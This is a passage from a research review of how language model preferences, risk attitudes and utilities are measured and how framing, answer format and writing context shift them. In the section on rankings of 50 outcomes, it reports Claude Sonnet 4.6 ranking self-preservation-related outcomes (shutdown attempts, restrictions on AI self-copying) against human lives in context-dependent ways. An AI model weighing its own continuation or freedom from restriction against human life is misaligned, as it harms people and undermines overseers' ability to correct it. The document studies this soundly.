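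The estimates also depend on the wording. When the researchers presented the same portfolios in a compact list, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. The model went from the second most risk-averse of the seven open models to the least, and was almost risk neutral. The utility function fitted the choices from each version of the prompt well, with an R² of 0.89.

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk. They chose a value of β, calculated the gap it implied between the scores of "A" and "B" for each pair of portfolios, and trained the model to reproduce that gap. They also penalized position bias. On pairs not used in training, a target β of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. Both trained models scored above 0.98 for reflexivity, compared with 0.836 before training.

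This shows that the method can recover a preference when one exists, much as Crosetto and Filippin's simulated choosers did for risk tasks. It also suggests that a firm needn't accept a model's default attitude to risk. But the training and the test used the same kind of question, and a model can learn to produce the right gap between two letters in portfolio questions without giving bolder advice when a user asks about changing careers.

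### Changing an outcome in steps

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They propose a test that uses new outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A when A is improved and B stays the same.

They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property such as the depth of a recession. After checks by people and by another model, 100 of these seven-step ladders remained. The researchers then had the tested model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 10 times in each order. The share of times the model picks an outcome should never fall as the outcome improves.

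On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the ladders passed when compared with a given statement, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. They could evidently tell which version was better, but often didn't apply that ranking consistently when comparing the versions with something else. If a model prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle.

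The pass rate understates the models' consistency in one respect, because a fall from ten wins in 20 to nine is enough to fail. About 77% of the sequences had a statistically significant upward trend. A version of GLM-4.5 without post-training scored lowest, even though its win rates followed a rising pattern more closely than those of most other models. The researchers scored it from its token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so tiny dips that 20 yes-or-no answers would have hidden probably counted as failures.

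In another respect, the pass rate is too generous. A sequence passes if it never falls, so a model that rejected all seven versions every time would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, but its average win rates hardly changed from step to step, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the changes between versions.

Ajayi and colleagues found that pass rates did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25% for the smallest version of GPT-5.4, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Reasoning raised these rates by 17 to 33 percentage points, so the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5's post-trained version from 79.5% to 70.7%.

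These results are compatible with the very low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. That paper's varied list of 500 outcomes produces many easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid. The ladders contain outcomes that differ only slightly, so a small change in how the model weighs a comparison can reverse the order. A utility function can therefore summarize a model's broad priorities well and still be unreliable for close decisions.

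### One ordering or several

Small inconsistencies might be noise around one ordering, as Thurstone's model assumes. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), using seven open models and four lists of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which American city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

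Suppose a model picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 84% of the time. If it has one ordering and every item has the same amount of noise, it should pick X over Z at least 84% of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

This does not by itself refute the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because the paper's version of Thurstone's model lets the noise differ between outcomes. If X, Y and Z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15, 0.5 and 0.5, a language model should pick X over Y 60% of the time, Y over Z 84% and X over Z only 69%. A cycle is harder to reconcile with these utilities, because in Thurstone's model the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from gpt-oss-20b, which chose to sacrifice a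 male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

One proposal is that a language model switches between several preference orderings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it ranks three items as XYZ a third of the time, YZX a third of the time and ZXY the rest. It will then pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. A statistical model with several orderings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ordering. The effective number of orderings ranged from one to almost five.

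Chawla and colleagues suggest that the different orderings reflect the conflicting values of the many people whose writing and ratings shaped the model. But it took almost five orderings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have correct answers that don't depend on values. The model was probably guessing, using different rules of thumb on different occasions. Such guessing could also explain some of the multiple orderings in answers to moral questions.

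### What a perfect fit leaves open

The factual lists also show that a good fit is weak evidence of preference. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for city populations, one for half-lives and one for the people in the path of the car, but the city result does not mean that it prefers large cities. The method recovers whatever the model uses to rank the options, which may be a preference, a belief or a rule for answering that kind of question.

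A program that always picks the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle or show position bias, and its fitted utilities would predict every held-out choice. The held-out pairs wouldn't reveal that it responds only to length, because they contain the same descriptions as the pairs used for fitting. Shortening a few descriptions would change the program's apparent values, even if the outcomes described stayed the same.

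Mazeika and colleagues tested for superficial rules of this sort by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation, rephrasing the instructions and replacing "A" and "B" with other labels. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout, so a rule as crude as counting letters is unlikely to explain them.

A model might follow a subtler rule that still gives consistent answers under all these changes, treating every such question as an ethics quiz and giving the answer it expects people to approve of. Its ordering of outcomes would then be stable in any language and could well become more coherent with scale, since more capable models are better at predicting what people approve of. Every check would still present a forced choice between the same outcomes, so none could show whether the model uses that ordering when it writes a news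 article or manages a budget.

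## Effects of answer format, framing and surrounding task

Researchers have tested whether a model's ordering of options holds beyond bare forced choices. They keep the options the same and vary the length of the answer, the language, the description of the situation, or the task the model is doing when it chooses.

### Answer length and language

Most tests of values ask for a letter or a few words, but people who consult a chatbot about a dilemma usually get several paragraphs. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the two formats on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. In one, Emma has to decide whether to make her health status public, which favors values such as honesty and courage, or keep it to herself, which favors independence and privacy. In the short format, models replied only "Action 1" or "Action 2". In the long format, they wrote exactly 5, 10 or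 20 arguments, starting with the action they agreed with and the values they considered most appropriate.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a ranking of 301 values. For the short answers, they used an algorithm designed to rate players in team video games, treating each dilemma as a match between two teams of values and raising the scores of the winning team. For the long answers, GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value ranked higher the earlier it first appeared. The two rankings correlated only weakly in the five families of small open models, though post-training raised the correlation somewhat.

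Some of this disagreement probably comes from the scoring. If a model tells Emma to speak out purely for the sake of honesty, courage also gains points because it supports the same choice, even though the model may not mention courage until its eighth argument. Noise also plays a part. When the researchers drew ten long answers per dilemma from the same model, the OLMo family's rankings agreed poorly with each other, so they were unlikely to agree well with any other ranking.

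Comparing long answers with each other avoids the scoring problem. Rankings based on 10 and 20 arguments per dilemma agreed more with each other than either did with rankings based on 5. The required length therefore seems to affect the rankings, although those based on 5 arguments may also differ because they use less data.

Changing the language of the prompt sometimes has a large effect. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini play the part of people who had answered lottery questions in surveys. The prompt gave each person's age, gender, education, income and city. For respondents from Nanjing and Hong Kong, the researchers wrote it in both English and Chinese. The table shows the average r, converted so that a lower number again means more risk aversion.

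| City and prompt language | Real respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, English | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Nanjing, Chinese | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Hong Kong, English | 0.24 | −0.62 | 0.49 |
| Hong Kong, Chinese | 0.24 | −0.65 | 0.61 |

In the Holt and Laury list, which the Nanjing survey used, someone with an r of 0.64 makes five safe choices and someone with an r of 0.05 makes seven. Translating the prompt therefore moved GPT-4o's average respondent by about two rows. The other three differences are much smaller. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were trained mostly on English text and misread cultural cues in Chinese, but this doesn't explain why o1-mini's result for Nanjing hardly changed.

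These scores measure a model's predictions of what residents of Nanjing would choose, not its own preferences. But the English prompt already named the city, so the Chinese version added no information about the respondent. GPT-4o's shift therefore looks like an artifact of how the question was asked. *Utility Engineering* found highly correlated utilities across languages, but its translation test could miss such a shift because correlation does not measure differences in level.

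### Sharing money with another player

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues had open models play a version of the dictator game and changed how they described it. Player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the pot that way. If B rejects the offer, A keeps the whole pot, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything.

The researchers described the game in three ways. In the first, the model advised player A. In the second, it read the same third-person description and then took the role of player A. In the third, the prompt addressed the model directly as one player, with the user as the other, and the pot was to be divided "between us". The table gives the estimated offers when the prompt didn't ask for reasons.

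| Model | Advises player A | Plays A, third person | Plays A, first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the pot made no meaningful difference. To measure how much each model disliked unequal outcomes, the researchers assumed that an offer of p is worth

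v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

to player A. The first term is the share A keeps, α is the penalty for getting more than B, and β is the penalty for getting less. As long as the offer is below half, raising it by one percentage point costs A one point of the pot but reduces the inequality by two. An even split is therefore best whenever α is above 0.5, and offering nothing is best when it is lower. The estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 is about 1.5. A meta-analysis that the researchers cite puts the figure for people at about 0.42. They conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

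One value of α can't describe a model that offers 44% in one version and 16% in the other while playing the same role. The adviser's answers are easier to reconcile, because someone may share her own money and still tell a client that he can legally keep all of his. The first-person version also changes the recipient from a stranger to the user. If the offers only reflected a tendency to please the user, both Mistral Small models should have offered more in that version, but they offered less.

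Phi 4 and Gemma 3 explained their offers in terms that fit the better-known ultimatum game, in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing. In the game they were playing, a rejection would have given the whole pot to the model making the offer. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 justified offering almost nothing on the expectation that the other player would "accept something rather than nothing". If these explanations reflect how the models chose, Phi 4 was generous partly to avoid a rejection that couldn't hurt it, and the formula would wrongly count that as a dislike of inequality.

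Cook and colleagues also tried to change the offers by hiding the social setting, for example by presenting the task as a currency exchange. In addition, they steered the models' internal activations with control vectors, much as Kocielnik and colleagues did with risk taking. Both methods reliably moved the models towards keeping more money. Telling a model to think like a particular person, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia, had less effect. In a second task, where the model accepted or rejected job offers, its choices were harder to fit to any stable level of patience and its preferences were more fragile.

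These interventions don't all test whether a preference is stable. A person who shares with strangers has no reason to share with a currency exchange, so being less generous in that case is not inconsistent. A control vector changes the model while the question stays the same, which shows that a tendency can be altered but not that it was absent beforehand. A persona is an instruction to answer as somebody else, and a model that ignores it may have firm preferences or may simply be poor at role-play.

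### When a frame should change a choice

Some changes of frame clearly shouldn't affect a choice. Telling a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate gives the same information as saying it has a 10% death rate. A different choice makes sense if the new description changes the outcomes, who receives them, or what the chooser knows about those people's wishes. That last possibility makes framing studies of language models hard to interpret, because models usually choose for someone else and have to infer what that person wants from a few sentences.

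Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested whether cues in a prompt change which products models choose in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*. Twelve models chose between standard and premium versions of products such as a chef's knife. Before the question, the prompt suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after the treat cue as after the practical one.

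After a plain request, such as "I need a chef's knife", the share of premium choices was 2.8 times closer to the share after treat-like cues than to the share after practical cues. The models already leaned towards premium products, and most of the difference between the two kinds of cue came from practical cues lowering that share rather than treat-like cues raising it.

The size of the effect also depended on the cue. When the shopper had earned a small reward and wanted a treat, models chose the premium version about 3.5 times as often as when she was making an ordinary purchase. A good assistant should take that cue into account, because the shopper has more or less said what she wants. When she was paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account, models chose the premium version 1.36 times as often. She could keep any unspent money with either payment method, so this smaller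 effect is harder to justify, because the method is much weaker evidence of which knife would suit her.

Cues even carried over from one product to another. The researchers gave seven of the models eight questions about other products, each with a treat-like or practical cue but no answer, followed by a question with no cue. The models chose the premium option 74% of the time when all eight cues were treat-like and 49% when all eight were practical. Using the earlier cues would be a sensible way to guess a shopper's taste if she had asked all nine questions, but a mistake if the questions were unrelated. We can't tell from the choices alone which the models assumed.

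The choices depended systematically on price and quality. Doubling the price of the premium product relative to the standard one lowered its share by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44. People tend to care less about price and more about quality when they buy a treat, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A researcher who measures how much a model will pay for quality in one setting therefore can't use the human pattern to predict what it will pay in another. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably make the four models tested less sensitive to cues, and it made two of them more sensitive.

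### Countries in five writing tasks

When a prompt mentions a treat or a gift card, the model is still recommending a product. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the deployment context, meaning the larger task in which the model makes a choice. They used five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary), and a bare question with no writing task. A line at the top of the prompt named the task, as in "You are writing a reddit post", and a line after the two options told the model to reason within that format. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing, and it had to pick one option, with no ties allowed.

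The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of these compared 15 countries on six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or more beautiful people, and the other two asked which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared two contexts at a time, testing whether choices between the same pairs of countries differed by more than chance. Of the 300 tests, 37% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected if context had no effect. The share ranged from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

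They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B to see whether smaller changes would have the same effect. Changing the temperature produced significant differences in 5% of comparisons, no more than expected by chance. Paraphrasing the prompt produced them in 10%, and changing the context in 37%. On the questions of taste, a new context moved a country by about one place in the ranking on average. Across all six questions, a new wording moved it by about a third of a place.

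The paraphrases were very mild, though. For instance, "writing a reddit post" became "composing a reddit post". The compact list that made one of Buchanan and Foster's models almost risk neutral changed the layout as well as the words. The experiment with countries shows that the writing task matters more than the choice of synonym, but it doesn't show that layout has little effect.

The percentage of significant comparisons also reflects how easy the differences were to detect, not how large they were. When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose without reasoning first, its answers became more consistent, so the test could detect smaller differences and the number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. Yet at least one important shift became smaller. Moving from the bare question to the vlog narrowed the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries on questions of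 taste by 2.0 places with reasoning, but by only 1.0 without it.

That gap matters because of an earlier audit, in which Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham asked ChatGPT to compare places more than 20 million times and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North, the richer part of the world. Trhlik and colleagues measured the same tendency by subtracting the average rank of the seven northern countries from that of the eight southern ones. A north-south gap of 7.5 means that every northern country ranks above every southern one. On questions of taste, Llama 3.3 70B had a north-south gap of 2.7 with the bare question and 0.7 with the vlog. On the two factual questions, the gap was 7.5 in every context.

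All five models favoured the North more than usual when they answered a bare question and the South more than usual when they wrote a vlog. An audit that uses only bare questions will therefore find more northern bias than the same models show in the other settings. Its result also may not hold for a different model, since three of the five (Mistral, Qwen and Claude) leaned towards the South overall on questions of taste.

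### Rankings of 50 outcomes

The other half of the experiment tested utilities, using 50 outcomes based on those in *Utility Engineering*, including sums of money, deaths averted in seven regions, animals saved, a nuclear war and attempts to shut the model down. The researchers asked each model about every pair of outcomes in all five contexts and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

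On average, the rankings from two contexts had a correlation of 0.96. This sounds like near-perfect agreement, but a list with such extreme outcomes can produce it even when the finer order is meaningless. Imagine a model that always sorts the 50 outcomes into the same five groups of ten, from best to worst, and shuffles the order within each group at random in every context. Ranks from 1 to 50 have a variance of 208.25, and ranks within a group of ten have a variance of 8.25. Only the order of the groups carries over, so the expected correlation between two contexts is

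(208.25 − 8.25) / 208.25 ≈ 0.96

The real models ranked outcomes similarly even within categories such as money or animals, where the average correlation between two contexts was still between 0.88 and 0.96. But as the example shows, the overall correlation is a very poor guide to close decisions, and those did change. An outcome's rank differed significantly in 21.9% of comparisons between two contexts. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. This second figure is much higher partly because each outcome was compared across all ten pairs of the five contexts. The average shift was 2.5 places out of 50.

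Some of the shifts involved choices that people would care about. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting one death there. It did so for two regions when it wrote a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. Reddit was the most disruptive setting, and shifts were 39% larger in comparisons that involved it than in the rest. Claude also ranked debts and a crash in the US housing market higher in the Reddit setting than elsewhere.

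Trhlik and colleagues describe human life and self-preservation as two of the least stable categories and point out that the strongest safety conclusions of earlier work depend on them. The evidence of instability is better for human life, which had 14 outcomes, than for self-preservation, which had only four. Three of the five models put those four in the same order in every context, although the outcomes did move up and down relative to the rest of the list. A low correlation between two rankings of four items is also weak evidence, because swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

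### One exchange rate in two contexts

To compare exchange rates between outcomes across the five contexts, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's in each context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged across the models.

A made-up example shows what such a change can mean. Suppose a model has these utilities:

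| | Bare question | Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Averting one death | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Receiving $1 million | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange rate | 3.0 | 2.0 |

In a direct choice between averting the death and $1 million, the model is equally likely to avert the death with the bare question and when writing for Reddit. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, Thurstone's formula gives a probability of Φ(1.5 − 0.5) with the bare question and Φ(2.0 − 1.0) for Reddit, both of which are 84%. The model still seems to value a life more with the bare question, because the rate is 1.5 times as high. The two prompts differ only in how the outcomes compare with no change. For example, the model prefers $1 million to no change 69% of the time with the bare question and 84% of the time when writing for Reddit.

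The rate therefore depends on how the model values "no change" as well as on how it values the two outcomes being compared. This matters in practice because Mistral's answers strongly disfavored the status quo when it wrote for Reddit. Rates also become extreme when the second outcome is worth about as much as no change, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. This may explain why, for one in twenty of Mistral's pairs, the highest rate was more than 155 times the lowest.

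A rate of 3 also doesn't mean that the model would trade a life for $3 million. That would be true only if its utility rose in proportion to the money. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in the sum adds 0.2 to its utility, and that a life has 1 more unit of utility than $1 million in both contexts. A life is then equivalent to five tenfold increases from $1 million, or $100 billion, in both contexts, even though the exchange rate falls from 3 to 2. Trhlik and colleagues write that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts, because the rates between money and lives varied 1.89-fold. That conclusion doesn't follow unless the models' utility is proportional to money.

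Part of the 2.47-fold range must also be noise, because dividing the highest of five noisy estimates by the lowest gives more than 1 even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55-fold. The researchers ran their paraphrase test only on the countries, so it can't show how much a new wording would change the exchange rates. Without reasoning, Qwen's median range fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold, so much of that model's variation arose during its written reasoning. None of this affects the changes in rank, which don't depend on where zero is.

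### A bare question as a context

The answer to the bare question also depends on context. When a prompt names no job or audience, the model still answers as its default character, usually an assistant talking to a stranger. Leaving out the Reddit post is therefore not a reason to treat this answer as the model's real preference and the other four as distortions.

The written reasoning supports this. When given the bare question, models wrote in a formal style with almost the same vocabulary as in the news articles, and they hedged more than in any other setting, using words such as "perhaps" and "might". Their utilities weren't in the middle of the range either. Only Reddit differed more from the other contexts than the bare question did.

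Asking a model a bare question is the right way to predict what it will say to the many people who ask bare questions. The result is misleading when researchers present it as the model's average behavior in other settings, or as its underlying preference.

### Changed preferences or different audiences

The models may have fitted their answers to the task without any change in their preferences, as a speechwriter may praise nuclear power for one politician and wind farms for another without changing her mind about either. When a prompt asks for a vlog script and a preferred country, the model could name the country that would make the better video. Its own ordering of countries, if it has one, would then stay the same, and only its prediction about the audience would change.

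Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether context changes the model's preferences or its guesses about what users expect. They argue that their claim about context holds in either case. That is right for a newspaper that wants to know how a model will treat different countries in its articles, because the articles will contain the same bias either way. But someone who wants to know whether the model has lasting preferences needs to know which of the two changed.

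Several results fit the idea that models were adapting to an audience. All five shifted in the same direction when they wrote a vlog, which random instability would not produce. Claude, the most capable of the five, changed its choices between countries most often, and the smallest Llama did so least often. In the shopping experiment, Sun and colleagues also found that frontier models were the most sensitive to cues, and suggest that these models may be inferring the shopper's wishes. A model that is better at inferring what people want should react more to hints about them. However, models that learned from similar text could also share associations with vlogs without adapting to an audience.

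The factual questions are harder to explain this way. Life expectancy doesn't depend on who is reading, yet Claude's choices on that question differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts. Some of these differences may come from countries with similar figures, where a small change in the model's reasoning can change the answer. But they can't be changes in what the model values, so a similar change on a question of taste isn't necessarily a change in preference.

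Researchers could separate the explanations by stating in the prompts for both the news article and the vlog that the audience wants an impartial comparison, so that the model's guesses about the audience would differ less. They could also let the model finish the vlog script and then ask, in the same conversation, which country it would choose if nobody were going to watch. If the rankings became similar in both tests, the original differences would look more like adjustments to the audience than changes in preference. If the rankings still differed, the model's preferences themselves would seem to depend on the task.

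The paper concludes that reported preferences and utilities measure a model in a context, not fixed properties of the model, and that safety assurances from one setting offer limited assurance in another. This is well supported for close trade-offs. For example, an auditor who used only bare questions would never have seen Claude rank a restriction on AI above a human life. The conclusion holds less well for the overall order of preferences, which was stable. The models reliably ranked a nuclear war near the bottom whether they were writing news or vlogs, so an auditor who measured that ranking in one of the five settings could have correctly predicted it in the other four.

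## Stated and revealed preferences in models

Economists pay participants in experiments because people may choose differently when their answers have no consequences. A student who says she would gamble for $77 loses nothing if she would actually refuse.

Holt and Laury's first experiment seemed to confirm this, since larger prizes made people more cautious only when the money was real. But the participants always faced the large real prizes after the small ones, so experience with the list might have changed their choices. Holt and Laury therefore ran a second experiment, in which 168 students each completed the list only once. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7. Multiplying hypothetical prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7.

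Payment hardly mattered at the original small prizes. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) also found no significant differences between paid and unpaid choices in four standard risk tasks with students, private investors and professional investors. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* and found that payment usually leaves average performance unchanged, but tends to make people less generous and less risk seeking. Payment matters more when a task takes effort. In *Real incentives really matter*, Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) found that people worked much less hard for hypothetical rewards than for real ones, even when the hypothetical sums were enormous.

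### Choices without consequences

A language model gains nothing from winning a lottery, so researchers can't run the paid version of the experiment. Promising a model money doesn't seem to work as an incentive either. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudokus. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, and some told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither had a detectable effect on performance. The models solved only a quarter of the Sudokus, so there was room for improvement. But they may already have been doing their best, so the result doesn't show that they are indifferent to money.

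Studies of models usually call a preference "revealed" if the model chooses an option in a described scenario, and "stated" if it answers a general question, such as whether privacy matters more than creativity. Economists would call both stated preferences.

The distinction researchers have borrowed between stated and revealed preferences is weaker for models than for people. If a woman says she cares about clean air but buys the cheaper, dirtier car, her purchase has consequences for her, which is a reason to trust it over her words. A model's choice of "A" in a scenario has no more consequences for it than a general statement does. If the two disagree, we learn that the model answers abstract and concrete questions differently, but not which answer is closer to a real preference. Fish and colleagues found a link between survey answers and advice, but this is also a link between two kinds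 of text.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of the gap between values and actions for relying on multiple-choice questions and on prompts that draw attention to values. Some newer tests, such as *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), require the model to act in a working software environment.

### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and other subjects, and several concrete scenarios for each. They asked every general question in ten wordings and counted how often the model endorsed a principle. Then they counted how often it followed the same principle in the scenarios. Their simpler measure of deviation is

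D = |P(principle in scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

A model that endorses a principle in 90% of its general answers but follows it in 60% of the scenarios has a D of 0.3. The average D was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, GPT-4.1 deviated more (0.466) than Gemini (0.260).

Noise inflates these figures because D can't be negative. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would have the same underlying probability in both settings, but its average D would be about 0.18 with ten general questions and ten scenarios.

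The researchers also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It averaged 0.697 for GPT and 0.424 for Gemini, and they conclude that context has a deeper effect on GPT's internal principles. But both measures are calculated from the same answers, so neither is better evidence of what happens inside the model. The divergence gives more weight to a change when the general answers were nearly unanimous. A fall from 90% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.31, while a rise from 50% to 80% gives 0.19. If the general answers were unanimous and the scenarios all went the other way, the divergence would be infinite. This seems to have happened with one of GPT's risk questions, where D was 1, so the published divergence of 2.514 must depend on some adjustment.

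Some of the scenarios don't test the principle that the model endorsed. GPT said that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to make a car swerve into one person to save five. When the car would hit two people instead of one, it chose not to swerve. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but a person can consistently accept one death and not two. GPT also agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. It then had to explain why, as an employee who had contributed less than others, it insisted on equal bonuses. It answered that performance is hard to measure, although it had attributed the same demand from a colleague to self-interest. That is a double standard, but GPT didn't say in either answer how the company should divide the bonuses.

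A pair of questions about dating gives clearer evidence that a seemingly irrelevant detail can change GPT's choice. Answering as Peter, GPT preferred a very attractive woman to one with average looks who earned $20,000 more. Answering as Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it preferred the man who earned more. GPT justified Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed, so its explanation was a poor guide to the cause of its choice. But GPT may have been predicting what a typical man or woman would do, so the choices don't show that it has a preference of its own.

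Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but excluded it from the comparison because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the prompts allowed only two options. It did choose in the scenarios. Gu and colleagues suspect that training taught Claude to avoid criticism by not committing itself. It is also possible that Claude followed no single principle across all the cases, in which case its neutral answers were accurate.

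### Adding "equal" and "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models are allowed to give neutral answers. It used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from a framework that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues based on principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

To measure stated preferences, they had 24 models compare the values in pairs, without any context, and ranked each value by the share of comparisons it won. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one faced by an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. An annotating model had already listed the values that supported each action. As in Nair and Wang's study, they counted the values behind the chosen action as winning against those behind the other, and used these results to make a second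 ranking. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

Besides the usual forced choice, the researchers used an expanded version in which models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depends. They removed all these neutral answers before ranking the values.

| General comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
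| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models were the same in all three set-ups, so depending on the answer options, a researcher could have concluded that Llama's choices follow its values or that they barely do. The link between capability and the gap between stated and revealed preferences also depended on the answer options. Among the 16 models with a capability score, more capable models had a smaller gap in the second set-up (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no significant link in the other two.

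### Why removing neutral answers has opposite effects

Suppose a model compares truthfulness with each of the other 15 values. It firmly prefers truthfulness to six of them, firmly prefers two to truthfulness, and has no general view about the remaining seven. When it compares adaptability with the other 15, it firmly prefers adaptability to two, firmly prefers six to adaptability, and again has no general view about seven.

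If the model can give neutral answers and the researchers remove them, truthfulness wins six of eight comparisons (75%) and adaptability wins two of eight (25%). If the model has to choose, it must also settle the other seven comparisons, perhaps by picking the word that comes first in the alphabet. In the worst case, adaptability wins all seven and truthfulness loses all seven, so adaptability ranks higher, with nine wins in 15 (60%) to truthfulness's six (40%). If the model usually puts truthfulness first in the dilemmas, removing the neutral answers makes the stated order match its choices again, and the correlation rises.

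Mahajan and colleagues' explanation is plausible. They could test it by reanalyzing the forced answers using only the pairs on which the same model was decisive in the expanded version. If the correlation for Llama then rose from 0.2 to about 0.7, weak comparisons would be the cause of the low correlation. If it did not, the extra options must have changed the other answers too.

Removing neutral answers to the dilemmas can leave too few decisions to rank the values. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. A model that is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 60 decisions for ranking 16 values. If creativity plays a part in six of those decisions, a different choice in one of them changes creativity's share of wins by 17 percentage points.

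The remaining decisions are also not a random sample. A model weighing creativity against protection from harm may pick a side only when the possible harm is trivial. Creativity would then win most of the decisions that are counted, even if the model would usually choose protection when forced to choose. This selection could make a correlation negative, and so could chance, because correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items have a standard deviation of about 0.26. A slightly negative result therefore doesn't mean that a model acts against its stated values.

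The calculation also ignores consistent neutrality. If a model answers "it depends" both when it compares truthfulness with privacy and when it faces a dilemma where they conflict, its two answers match, but neither is counted. Mahajan and colleagues had to leave out models with more than 99% neutral answers. They point out that counting neutral answers as ties would make it impossible to rank the values properly, and recommend that future studies model neutrality explicitly.

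They also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and telling it always to follow the higher value. This raised the correlation for a few models but often lowered it, consistently so for Claude models. A strict ranking may be a bad summary of what a model prefers, because it puts the higher value first even when almost nothing is at stake for that value and a great deal is at stake for the lower one.

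### What "it depends" could mean

A doctor may say "it depends" when asked whether privacy matters more than protecting others, and still know what to do in every case she meets. She won't tell an employer about a patient's back pain, but she will report a dangerous infection to the health authorities. Her preference is conditional, so she can choose between the two values in each case without ranking them in the abstract. Someone who has never thought about privacy might also say "it depends", but because they have no preference.

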